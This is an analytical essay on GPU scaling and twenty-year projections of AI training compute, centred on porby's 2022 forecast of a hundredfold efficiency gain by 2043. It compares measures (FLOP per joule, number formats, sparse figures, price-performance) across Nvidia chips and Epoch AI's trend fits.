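# GPU scaling and twenty-year projections of AI training compute

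## The hundredfold claim and the terms needed to judge it

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for video games. Since the early 2010s, AI developers have used them, along with related chips such as Google's tensor processing units, to train neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators. Training means running a network on many examples and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch. For a large model, this takes thousands of chips weeks or months. GPU scaling is the improvement of these chips from one generation to the next. It matters to forecasts of AI progress because better chips make larger training runs affordable. But developers can also make a run larger by buying more chips, so chip quality and the amount of computation used to train a model are separate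 quantities, and they have grown at very different rates.

In September 2022, the pseudonymous author porby posted *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* on the discussion site LessWrong. In it, porby estimated a 70% chance that chips would become at least a hundred times more computationally efficient at machine-learning tasks by 2043.

The essay was an entry for a prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the year probably comes from one of the contest's questions. Nick Beckstead, who announced the prize that month, asked for the probability that "AGI will be developed by January 1, 2043". AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant, roughly, AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Beckstead put the probability at 20% and offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved his estimate down to 10% or up to 45%. FTX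 then filed for bankruptcy, and he added a note that the prizes would very likely not be paid.

Hardware was a secondary topic in the entry. porby expected AGI around 2030 and was more than 90% confident that existing chips would be enough for it, given the right software. He called the calculations around the hundredfold figure napkin math. Every forecast in *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* is also conditional on the world staying "at least remotely normal", so a war that destroyed the chip factories would not count against them.

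### The reasons behind the forecast

The essay's case starts with demand. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, took in $151 million from data centres in the quarter ending July 2016, $655 million three years later and $3.806 billion in the quarter ending July 2022, a 25-fold rise in six years. Its gaming revenue rose only about 5.3-fold from its lowest quarter to its highest, even with help from cryptocurrency miners, and porby inferred that machine learning drove most of the difference. These revenue figures bear directly on how many chips companies buy but only indirectly on how good the chips are, since the revenue pays for the engineers and factories behind the next generation.

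Specialisation affects quality more directly. According to porby, training speed roughly doubled from Nvidia's V100 chip (2017) to its A100 (2020), and Nvidia claimed about another factor of four for the H100 (2022) on a GPT-3-like model, though he told readers to treat the manufacturer's figure with caution. The number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, rose only from 54 billion in the A100 to 80 billion in the H100. That is a factor of 1.5, leaving a factor of about 2.7 to explain, and he credited much of it to designers reshaping the chip around machine learning. Some of the gain came from using more power. In their main server versions, the A100 draws up to 400 watts and the H100 up to 700, so a fourfold gain in speed is about a 2.3-fold gain in work done per unit of energy.

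porby granted that the shrinking of transistors had slowed but expected at least a few more doublings from manufacturing. He argued that scaling would stop only if specialisation and manufacturing both stopped improving. That seems right, but the forecast can fail even if both keep improving, because it needs their combined progress to stay above a certain yearly rate. In answer to that worry, he pointed to the physical room left for improvement, roughly calculating that the H100 used about a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for its work.

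### The exchange with Jacob Cannell

In the comments under *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the energy use of brains and chips, called its treatment of physical limits naive. porby asked what probability Cannell would give to a tenfold and to a hundredfold improvement in efficiency for machine-learning tasks within 20 years, on GPUs or any other hardware. Cannell answered 95% and 65%, and porby replied that they were in almost perfect agreement.

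Cannell and porby agreed on a hundredfold gain but measured it differently. Cannell assumed that "efficiency" meant training performance per dollar. porby's forecast comes at the end of a passage on operations per unit of energy, and he warns in the next paragraph that this is not the same as compute per dollar, because the price of the most advanced silicon wafers had "already skyrocketed". Suppose that a chip of 2043 does a hundred times the work of today's at the same power draw but costs four times as much. The hundredfold forecast would be correct per unit of energy, but Cannell's version would be wrong because the gain per dollar would be only 25-fold.

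The starting points may differ as well. Alongside his 95%, Cannell said that Hopper and Lovelace, the Nvidia generations then coming to market, would already provide a factor of two to four, so he was evidently counting from the generation before them. porby's headroom calculation started from the H100, which is a Hopper chip, but he gave no baseline for his forecast. If Cannell's range is right, a hundredfold gain over the older chips is a 25-fold to 50-fold gain over the H100.

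So the 65% does not independently confirm the 70%. It is still informative, because it is a high estimate on a related question from a critic who thought the physics was stated too confidently. He later explained that he objected to the quality of the analysis, and he agreed that existing hardware might already be enough for AGI.

### What a GPU does, and how to count it

An ordinary processor (CPU) has a small number of powerful cores, each good at long chains of dependent steps. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different data. This suits graphics because one pixel's colour rarely depends on the next pixel's, so the chip can compute them all at once.

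Neural networks also involve many independent calculations. A layer computes each number in its output by multiplying its input numbers by adjustable weights and adding the products. Doing this for many inputs together amounts to multiplying two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Each entry in the result is a separate sum of products that doesn't depend on the other entries. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mnk operations, half of them multiplications and half additions, so multiplying two square matrices with a thousand rows each takes about two billion. The chip also reuses each number it fetches from memory many times, which matters because fetching is slow. Since the V100, Nvidia's data-centre chips have included tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply small matrices.

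One such addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Forecasters sometimes confuse FLOP, an amount of work, with FLOP/s, the rate at which a chip does it.

Training compute is the total FLOP that go into training one model. For a standard language model there is a handy approximation:

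training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The factor of six counts two operations per weight to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how each weight should change. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers by six gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ that OpenAI reported. porby divided that total by 1.56 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the A100's peak speed in one of its modes, and got two billion seconds, or more than sixty years on one A100. A thousand A100s would need a little over three weeks if they always ran at peak speed.

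Real chips run below their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share of the peak that a training run achieves is its utilisation. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay on the pace of AI training, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s with a combined peak of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, using about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. That would take 32 days at full speed, or a bit over three months at a third of full speed. The essay also estimates that the raw speed of the largest training systems grows about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, though the 2026 figure is a projection. A single chip package gets about eight times faster over those years, and the remaining factor of about twenty comes from using more packages.

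Each of these figures also depends on a number format, which is the count and arrangement of bits that encode each number. FP64 uses 64 bits, FP32 uses 32, BF16 uses 16 and FP8 uses 8. With fewer bits, the multiplying circuits can be smaller and the chip has less data to move, but rounding is coarser. Neural networks work well despite coarse rounding, so developers have moved to shorter formats. On porby's figures, the H100 handles 32-bit numbers over seven times faster than 64-bit ones, and going from BF16 to FP8 about doubles the speed again. A claim that one chip is ten times faster than another therefore means little unless the format is known for both.

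### Four named laws

Writers on this subject often appeal to one of four common "laws" of progress. These are observations or engineering rules, not laws of nature, and they measure different things.

Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, not the chip's speed or energy use. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years.

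Dennard scaling explains why shrinking transistors used to make chips faster without making them hotter. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor κ, it can switch κ times faster, while its power and area both fall by a factor of κ². Each square millimetre of chip therefore uses the same power as before. This scaling stopped working in the mid-2000s, when leakage current kept voltages from falling much further.

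Koomey's law describes the growth of energy efficiency, the number of computations per joule. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues reported in 2011 that efficiency had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, and later analysis put the doubling time after 2000 at about 2.6 years. porby's comparison fits the long-run figure. ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, drew about 150 kilowatts for some 400 FLOP/s. The H100 performs roughly 400 trillion times as many operations per joule, which is a doubling every 1.6 years, though it does so in a less precise number format than ENIAC's ten decimal digits.

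Huang's law concerns the speed of GPUs on the work people buy them for. It is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in 2018 that his company's GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years, well ahead of Moore's law. It has no agreed benchmark, and the gains it covers can come from shorter number formats and better software as well as better silicon.

The hundredfold forecast is a statement about Koomey's law. porby said as much: he expected that law to continue "with gradually slowing doubling times".

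### From a growth rate to a twenty-year multiple

Comparing the forecast with any of these requires putting them in the same units. If a quantity grows by a fraction r each year, then after T years it has grown by the multiple

M = (1 + r)^T

and its doubling time in years is

d = ln 2 / ln(1 + r), so that M = 2^(T/d).

If compute grows by a multiple M over T years, its yearly growth rate is r = M^(1/T) − 1. A hundredfold increase in twenty years gives r = 100^(1/20) − 1 = 0.26, or 26% a year. The doubling time is 20 / log₂ 100 = 20 / 6.64 = 3.0 years.

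Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives an annual rate in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Over twenty years, 40% a year compounds to a multiple of 1.4²⁰, or 837. The institute also describes the trend as a doubling every two years, which compounds to 1,024. Both rates are roundings of the same estimate, so the second significant digit of a growth rate can change a twenty-year projection by a fifth.

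| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Multiple after 20 years | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6.0 | 10 | Cannell's tenfold question |
| 26% | 3.0 | 100 | porby's forecast |
| 31% | 2.6 | 207 | Koomey's law after 2000 |
| 40% | 2.1 | 837 | Epoch AI, leading AI chips |
| 41% | 2.0 | 1,024 | Moore's law at two years |
| 56% | 1.6 | about 6,800 | Koomey's law, long-run rate |

The forecast is modest compared with a two-year Moore's law, which would give about a thousandfold gain in the same time. (This compares only rates, because transistor counts and energy efficiency are different quantities.) It is much less modest compared with the slower, post-2000 version of Koomey's law, which was porby's own reference point. Under that law, efficiency doubles every 2.6 years and would grow 207-fold if the pace held, but he expected it to slow. If the pace held for only the first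 decade, efficiency would grow about 14-fold, then would have to grow another sevenfold in the second decade, doubling every 3.6 years. If the doubling time averaged four years over the whole period, just one year longer than the forecast requires, the gain would be only 32-fold.

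## Choosing a measure of GPU progress

Whether GPU efficiency doubles every three years or every four depends partly on the measure. From Nvidia's H200 (2024) to its B300 (2025), 16-bit operations per joule rose about 1.4-fold and peak 8-bit speed about 2.3-fold. For racks of the newer chip, Nvidia claims up to 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt on one benchmark. All three numbers can be right because they measure different things, so a forecast of a hundredfold gain means little unless the forecaster specifies the measure.

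### Four measures

FLOP/s per chip matters to engineers who have to split a model across devices, since a few fast chips exchange less data than many slow ones. But it overstates technical progress, because a manufacturer can raise it by making the device bigger, hotter and more expensive. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compiled the specifications of 102 Nvidia chips released since 2007. The best chip of 2007 drew 171 watts, and the best of 2025 drew 1,100.

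Energy efficiency, in FLOP/J, is a chip's FLOP/s divided by its watts. It measures how much computing a company can get from a fixed power supply. It is the measure closest to porby's forecast, and the one that physics eventually limits. The chip's figure overstates the efficiency of a whole data centre, which also has to power ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling.

A company with a fixed budget cares about FLOP/s per dollar. But buyers pay Nvidia's price, not its manufacturing cost, so a shortage can make this measure worse even if the chip stays the same.

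Achieved training speed, which is peak speed times utilisation, determines how long a run takes. If a new chip has four times the peak speed but utilisation drops from 40% to 30%, training is only three times as fast. The drawback of this measure is that utilisation depends on the model, cluster and software as much as on the chip, and programmers keep improving it after the chip ships.

### Nvidia's chips from the V100 to Rubin

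The table gives theoretical maximum speeds for the main server version of each chip, in trillions of FLOP/s (TFLOP/s). These are dense figures, which exclude any speedup from skipping zeros. NVLink is Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Speed in shortest floating-point format (TFLOP/s) | Power (W) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
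| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 125 (FP16) | 300 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 312 (FP16, BF16) | 400 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | 700 | 3.35 | 0.9 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 9,000 (FP4) | 1,000 | 8 | 1.8 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 14,000 (FP4) | 1,100 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 35,000 (FP4) | under 2,500 | 22 | 3.6 |

The figures up to the B200 come from Nvidia's datasheets. The B300's power and FP4 speed come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, and Rubin's figures are Nvidia's, as reported by the hardware news sites Wccftech and Tom's Hardware. The A100's figure of 312 is twice porby's because he used its speed in TF32, a slower format.

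Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts per GPU. That figure covers everything on the site, so a fair H100 figure must include more than the GPU itself. Nvidia rates its eight-GPU DGX H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU. Adding a fifth for cooling and networking outside the server brings this to about 1,530 watts.

Performance per dollar is hard to measure because reliable GPU prices are hard to find. Nvidia negotiates with its large customers and sells mostly through server makers, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had trouble finding reliable release prices even in databases and on other websites. Jensen Huang said in March 2024 that a Blackwell chip (the generation of the B200 and B300) would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Its performance per dollar would be a third higher at the bottom of that range than at the top.

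Operating costs are a more reliable guide. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured how fast chips generate text with a large model from the Kimi K2 family when each user receives 40 tokens a second. A B300 produced 2,181 tokens a second at $0.29 per million tokens, and an H200 produced 867 at $0.39. Multiplying speed by cost per token gives about $2.28 an hour for the B300 and $1.22 for the H200, so the newer chip costs 1.9 times as much to use. The H200 can stand in for the H100 here because the two have the same peak speed.

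| Gain since the H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 2.3× | 2.3× | 4.0× |
| 8-bit speed | 2.3× | 2.3× | 8.8× |
| Speed in shortest format | 4.5× | 7.1× | 17.7× |
| 16-bit FLOP/J | 1.6× | 1.4× | 2.1–2.5× (whole site) |
| FLOP/J in shortest format | 3.2× | 4.5× | 9–11× (whole site) |
| 16-bit speed per hourly dollar | – | 1.2× | – |
| Speed in shortest format per hourly dollar | – | 3.8× | – |
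| Memory bandwidth | 2.4× | 2.4× | 6.6× |
| NVLink bandwidth | 2× | 2× | 4× |

At the forecast's pace, efficiency should have doubled in the three years from the H100 to the B300. It rose only 1.4-fold in 16-bit operations per joule, but 4.5-fold if the number format can change. Porby did not specify whether the format had to stay fixed, so the forecast looks like a failure by the first measure and a success by the second.

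Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Huang's law for letting the number format change, from FP16 on old chips to FP4 on new ones, which yields a rate of progress nearly double theirs. They also think it implausible that formats can keep getting shorter. Their objection is sound for a twenty-year extrapolation but weaker for a description of the past, because a developer who can train in FP8 does get the extra speed.

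Measuring progress in a single number format still leaves the choice of which format to use, because some improve faster than others. The H100 is twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, while Rubin is more than four times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's gain over the GB200, the B200's liquid-cooled rack version, at about 3.5-fold in FP8 but only 1.6-fold in FP16, and interprets this as a deliberate emphasis on short formats. At 64 bits, Rubin is no faster than the H100 outside the tensor cores, with 33 TFLOP/s against 34. A forecaster who relies on one format is assuming that Nvidia will continue to prioritize it.

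### Sparse figures, double dies and two H100s

Since the A100, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip some calculations when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Nvidia lists twice the peak speed for such sparse data, though ordinary training data and weights rarely fit the pattern. Its H100 datasheet gives 3,958 TFLOP/s in FP8 "with sparsity", while the dense speed is 1,979. Comparing a new chip's sparse speed with an old chip's dense speed doubles the apparent gain.

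Rubin's performance figures have a newer version of this problem. Nvidia quotes 35,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 for training and 50,000 for inference (running a finished model). Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, labels the higher figure sparse, and CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* labels it "effective". The fivefold gain over the GB200 in Tom's Hardware's report comes from dividing this 50,000 by the GB200's dense 10,000. Dividing Rubin's dense 35,000 by the same 10,000 gives a 3.5-fold gain.

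The word "GPU" has also changed meaning. An H100 has one compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A B200 package holds two, each near the largest size that chip-printing machines can make in one piece, and software treats the pair as one GPU. Per die, the B200's 16-bit speed is 1,125 TFLOP/s, 14% above the H100's. Rubin's is 2,000, about double the H100's. According to Lockwood, Nvidia first named the Rubin rack NVL144, for its number of dies, and then went back to NVL72, for its number of packages. Del Sozzo and colleagues count a package as one GPU, which is reasonable as long as everyone does the same. Measuring per joule or per dollar avoids the issue, because a second die adds to the power and the price as well as the speed.

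The measured gain in efficiency also depends on which H100 is the baseline. Besides the 700-watt server version, Nvidia sells a plug-in card that draws 350 watts and reaches 756 TFLOP/s in BF16, three-quarters of the server version's speed at half the power. The card therefore performs 2.16 trillion FLOP per joule, against 1.41 trillion for the server version. Slower chips tend to be more efficient because a higher clock speed needs a higher voltage, and the energy of each switch rises with the square of the voltage. The card may not hold its peak speed under a sustained load, so its real advantage is probably smaller. On these figures, the B200 is 1.6 times as efficient as the server version but only 1.04 times as efficient as the card.

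People mix up the two versions. A comparison on the website Dataku lists the B200's FP8 speed as 2.97 times the H100's, but it pairs the 350-watt H100 card's speed of 1,513 TFLOP/s with a power draw of 700 watts. With the server version's speed of 1,979 TFLOP/s, the ratio is 2.3.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

MLPerf is a set of standard tests on which companies submit measured results for their own hardware. HardverFokusz's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that in the September 2026 inference round, a system of 72 Rubin GPUs was 1.95 times as fast as GB300, the rack version of the B300. The two systems were presumably the same size. From the dense peak figures, one would expect Rubin to be about 2.5 times as fast in FP4 or 3.9 times as fast in FP8.

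Some of the shortfall may be temporary. The Decoder reports Nvidia's claim that software alone made GB300 racks 2.7 times faster on one model within six months. That is a larger gain than the one from GB300 to Rubin. Software gains in training were smaller. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that Nvidia's results on unchanged hardware improved by 20% to 85%, depending on the model. Comparing a mature chip with a new one therefore understates the new chip, while comparing an old result with a new one counts software gains as hardware progress.

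Nvidia promises that Rubin servers can train the model DeepSeek-R1 with a quarter as many GPUs as B200 servers, according to a datasheet distributed by the hardware supplier PNY. Rubin's peak speed in FP8 or FP4 is 3.9 times the B200's. To need only a quarter as many GPUs, Rubin would therefore have to reach at least as large a share of its peak speed as the B200 does, and the inference results so far don't show that.

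### When memory and communication set the pace

A chip can't multiply numbers that haven't arrived. The time for any step is therefore at least the larger of two quantities:

time ≥ max(operations ÷ peak FLOP/s, bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)

A language model with 70 billion weights in FP8, at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, an H100 has to perform about 140 billion operations, which take 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. It also has to read all the weights from memory, which takes 21 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes a second. The arithmetic units therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would barely reduce the time per token.

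The remedy is to serve many users together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. On the H100, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time at roughly 300 simultaneous requests. On Rubin in FP4, they take equal time at about 400, because its arithmetic has sped up more than its memory.

Nvidia in effect tested improving memory alone when it made the H200. The think tank IFP notes that the H200 contains the same compute die as the H100. Its peak FLOP/s is also the same, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and 1.4 times the bandwidth, at 4.8 terabytes a second. GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* cites an Nvidia claim that the H200 runs the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 up to 1.9 times faster than the H100. Because that speedup is larger than the increase in bandwidth, the extra memory capacity probably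 helped too, by making room for more requests at once.

Large models also need many chips working together. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the cost and speed of inference with four constraints: arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth, and latency (the delay before data starts to arrive). Epoch AI explains that slow links also leave chips waiting for data during training. NVLink bandwidth has grown fourfold since the H100, which matches the gain in 16-bit speed but is far below the 17.7-fold gain from moving to FP4.

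FLOP/s is usually a better measure for training than for inference, because training processes very large batches and reuses each weight many times. The exception is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, so part of the training run is inference.

### Epoch's Inference Performance Index

AI agents make the memory problem worse. An agent works through a task in many steps, and at each step the model draws on a long record of what came before. Systems cache intermediate results for that record to avoid recomputing them. Users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation mostly needs its own cache. According to SemiAnalysis, long conversations fill the fast memory and force systems to move cached data between chips or into slower storage.

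In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which takes memory and communication between chips into account. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this index, one GB300 equals eight H200s, though its peak 8-bit speed is only a little over twice that of one H200.

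*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) combined the index with chip sales. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the agentic inference capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold (90% interval: 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips accounted for about 73% of the inference capacity in mid-2026 but only half of the peak computing capacity.

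Both figures rise when companies buy more chips, so neither is a rate of chip improvement. The ratio between them is more informative here. For each unit of peak speed, the average chip in the stock could serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before, a gain that FLOP/s does not measure.

The index also has a weakness, because it models potential performance and ignores how mature the software is. When Epoch checked it on the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. If every chip fell short by half, the growth figure would not change. If only Blackwell chips did, growth could be as low as 2.9-fold, barely more than the growth in peak speed. The eightfold jump is also unlikely to repeat soon, because Epoch's model predicts only a 2.2-fold gain from GB300 to Rubin.

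### A forecast that someone can grade

The hundredfold forecast leaves open most of the choices above. A version that a stranger could check in 2043 would have to settle five things:

- Quantity: for example, peak dense FLOP per joule, with sparse and "effective" figures excluded.
- Number format: BF16 throughout, with a separate forecast for the shortest format in which developers train leading models. The second is a safeguard in case chips of the 2040s treat BF16 as Nvidia now treats FP64.
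- Baseline chip: the 700-watt H100, at 1.41 trillion FLOP per joule, puts the target at 141 trillion. The 350-watt card would put it at 216 trillion.
- System boundary: the GPU package at its rated power. A forecast for whole data centres needs a whole-site baseline too, which for the H100 is roughly 0.65 trillion FLOP per joule.
- Date: a chip that customers can buy by 1 January 2043, not one that a manufacturer has announced. Lockwood's notes preserve an earlier specification for Rubin with a memory bandwidth of 13 terabytes a second, which Nvidia later raised to 22.

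## Fitting the past trend and extending it with an error range

A forecaster who has chosen a measure still needs a growth rate. Published rates for AI chips run from about 20% a year to 62%. Over twenty years, 20% compounds to a 38-fold gain and 62% to about 16,000-fold. Researchers get different rates mainly because they include different chips, number formats and prices, and very little of the spread is measurement error.

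### From a list of chips to a growth rate

Nearly everyone uses the same method. The researcher lists chips with their release dates, takes the natural logarithm of the measure, and finds the straight line that lies closest to the points:

ln y = a + b × t

Here y is the measure, t is the release date in years, and the fit estimates a and b. The fit uses the logarithm of y because steady percentage growth makes a straight line only on a logarithmic scale, and because the few newest and fastest chips would otherwise determine the result. The growth rate is e^b − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / b, so a slope of 0.282 means growth of 33% a year, or a doubling every 2.46 years.

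Collecting the data takes more judgement than fitting the line. For a study of price-performance, Epoch AI merged two existing lists of graphics chips and removed the duplicates. It dropped chips from before 2006 because it could not verify their speeds and because they predate general-purpose computing on GPUs. It also discarded the 16-bit speeds of 20 chips, which were listed at about one-sixtieth of their 32-bit speeds. The final dataset had 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, the newest from 2021.

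Many researchers use a bootstrap to put an error range on the slope. They draw chips at random from the list, allowing repeats, until they have a new list of the same length. They fit the line again, repeat this perhaps a thousand times, and report the range that holds the middle 90% of the slopes. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated their ranges from the regression's standard errors instead. Both kinds of range show how much the slope depends on which chips happen to be in the list, but neither accounts for the possibility that the trend will change.

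### The main fits

Across all 470 GPUs, 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. It doubled every 2.95 years among the 57 GPUs that offered the best value in their month. Among the 26 that researchers had used for notable machine-learning models, it doubled every 2.07 years, but the interval is wide, from 1.54 to 3.13 years, because there are so few chips.

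Epoch AI suspected that the machine-learning group showed a faster rate partly because laboratories had started buying better GPUs. The older GPUs in the group were average for their time, while the newer ones were among the best. Epoch AI settled on a doubling time of 2.5 years and considered anything below two or above three implausible. It also warned that estimates from small samples are fragile, citing an earlier figure of 1.8 years for one kind of 16-bit arithmetic that rested on nine data points.

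Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) analyzed 47 chips common in machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. Their 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, and speed per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for the 33 chips with usable prices. Some chips, such as Google's, were only available for rent, so the study estimated a purchase price from the rental price, assuming the cloud company made a 40% profit margin. Energy efficiency doubled every 3.0 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every four years.

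Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed rose 62% a year from 2007 to 2025, doubling every 1.43 years. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* gives only 36% a year, and treats the gains from tensor cores as additional. Del Sozzo and colleagues include those gains in a single series. They use 32-bit speed as a substitute before 2016, when Nvidia's data-centre chips had no 16-bit circuits, and tensor-core speed from 2017 for chips that have tensor cores. They reason that tensor cores and ordinary cores compete for the same area of silicon, so adding one kind means giving up some of the other.

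That fairly describes what buyers received, but it is a riskier basis for extrapolation. The switch to 16-bit tensor cores raised speed roughly tenfold once, and the fitted line spreads this jump over eighteen years as though it were part of the normal pace. Huang's law has the same problem to a greater degree. Nvidia's 2024 version, which also counts sparse speed for the newest chip, gives a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year.

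Release prices in the Nvidia data rose about 15% a year, which reduces the 62% growth to 41% per dollar. Adjusting for inflation would raise the per-dollar rate by a few points. The per-dollar fit leaves out about a third of the chips because Del Sozzo and colleagues found no usable price for them. Power rose 4.6% a year across all the chips and 8.6% for the best chip of each year. Memory bandwidth grew 23% a year, much more slowly than speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that these rates will last, since shorter formats and multi-die packages may soon yield smaller gains.

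### Why the price figure rose from 37% to 49%

Epoch AI has raised its estimate of price-performance growth more than once. When it launched its database of machine-learning hardware, it reported that leading chips became 30% more cost-effective each year. It later reported 37%. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, now gives 49% a year since 2023.

The 37% appears to come from an analysis of leading data-centre GPUs. For each GPU, Epoch AI divided the launch price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight and adjusted for inflation. Each chip counts once, on its release date, however many units Nvidia sells.

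For the 49%, Epoch AI looked at purchases. In each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the total performance of all the AI chips sold by the total spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

A popular chip counts for more than a rare one. The sums cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and use the price of the chip module without its server.

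Anyone can repeat this fit from the published sales table. In the first quarter of 2023, the average dollar bought 0.92 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s in 2025. By the second quarter of 2024 the ratio had only reached 0.98, but by the end of 2025 it was 2.33. A line fitted to the natural logarithms of all twelve quarterly values has a slope of 0.0998 per quarter, or 0.399 per year, which is growth of 49% a year. The first and last quarters alone give 40%.

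The two results differ because growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The twelve quarters in effect cover a single change of chip generation. The bootstrap gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which just includes the old 37%. That range is probably too narrow, because neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips and so aren't independent.

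Some of the 49% also comes from price changes and number formats rather than better chips. Performance per dollar for the H100 and H200 line rose from 0.80 to 1.00 over the three years with no change in the hardware. Epoch AI assumes that the price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, and inflation accounts for the rest. The study multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip's score doesn't rise if it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. But the B300 is about three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so its rack version scores a third higher per dollar than the B200's, even though the two chips have the same 16-bit speed.

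Data from a longer period give some support for 49%. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, an Nvidia chip from 2016. That is also an improvement of 49% a year over nine years, although it again includes the arrival of tensor cores.

The spending-weighted rate is more useful for next year's budget because it describes what customers buy. But it can overstate growth in a twenty-year projection. Buyers who switch from old chips to new ones raise the average faster than the chips improve, and this extra growth ends once nearly everyone buys the newest generation. The release-date method avoids this problem.

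### Two years or three for energy efficiency

The gap between Epoch AI's two estimates for energy efficiency matters more for porby's forecast, which needs efficiency to double every three years. The 2023 study estimated a doubling time of 3.0 years, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 3.3. A year later, Epoch AI reported a doubling every two years.

The 2023 figure uses only 32-bit arithmetic and ignores tensor cores. By that measure the most efficient chip was Nvidia's L40, a relative of its gaming cards, at 0.30 trillion FLOP per joule. The 2024 figure tracks the leading chips at their 16-bit tensor speeds. By that measure the H100 reaches 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule, and Meta's in-house MTIA chip up to 2.1 trillion. The slower 2023 trend therefore leaves out the circuits that perform most of the computation in AI training, while the faster 2024 trend includes the one-time gain from introducing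 them.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit operations per joule rose 55% a year, doubling every 1.6 years, for the best Nvidia data-centre chip of each year since 2007. An older study by Sun and colleagues, which Epoch AI cites, covered more than 4,000 GPUs and found a doubling only every three to four years.

Starting the series with the V100, which already had tensor cores, excludes the tensor-core jump. From the V100 (2017) to the B300 (2025), Nvidia's main server chips improved about 4.9-fold in 16-bit operations per joule. That is 22% a year, or a doubling every 3.5 years. If the series stops at the B200 in 2024, the rate is 27% a year and the doubling time is 2.9 years. With only five chips in the series, one disappointing release is enough to move the trend from just above the required pace to well below it.

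The next table extends each fit at a constant rate. The last column counts from the start of 2023, twenty years before porby's deadline.

| Measure | Chips and period | Doubling time (years) | Multiple after 20 years | Year of 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.46 | 280 | 2039 |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 57 best-value GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.95 | 110 | 2042 |
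| 32-bit speed per dollar | 26 GPUs used in machine learning, 2006–2021 | 2.07 | 810 | 2036 |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 33 machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 | 2.1 | 740 | 2036 |
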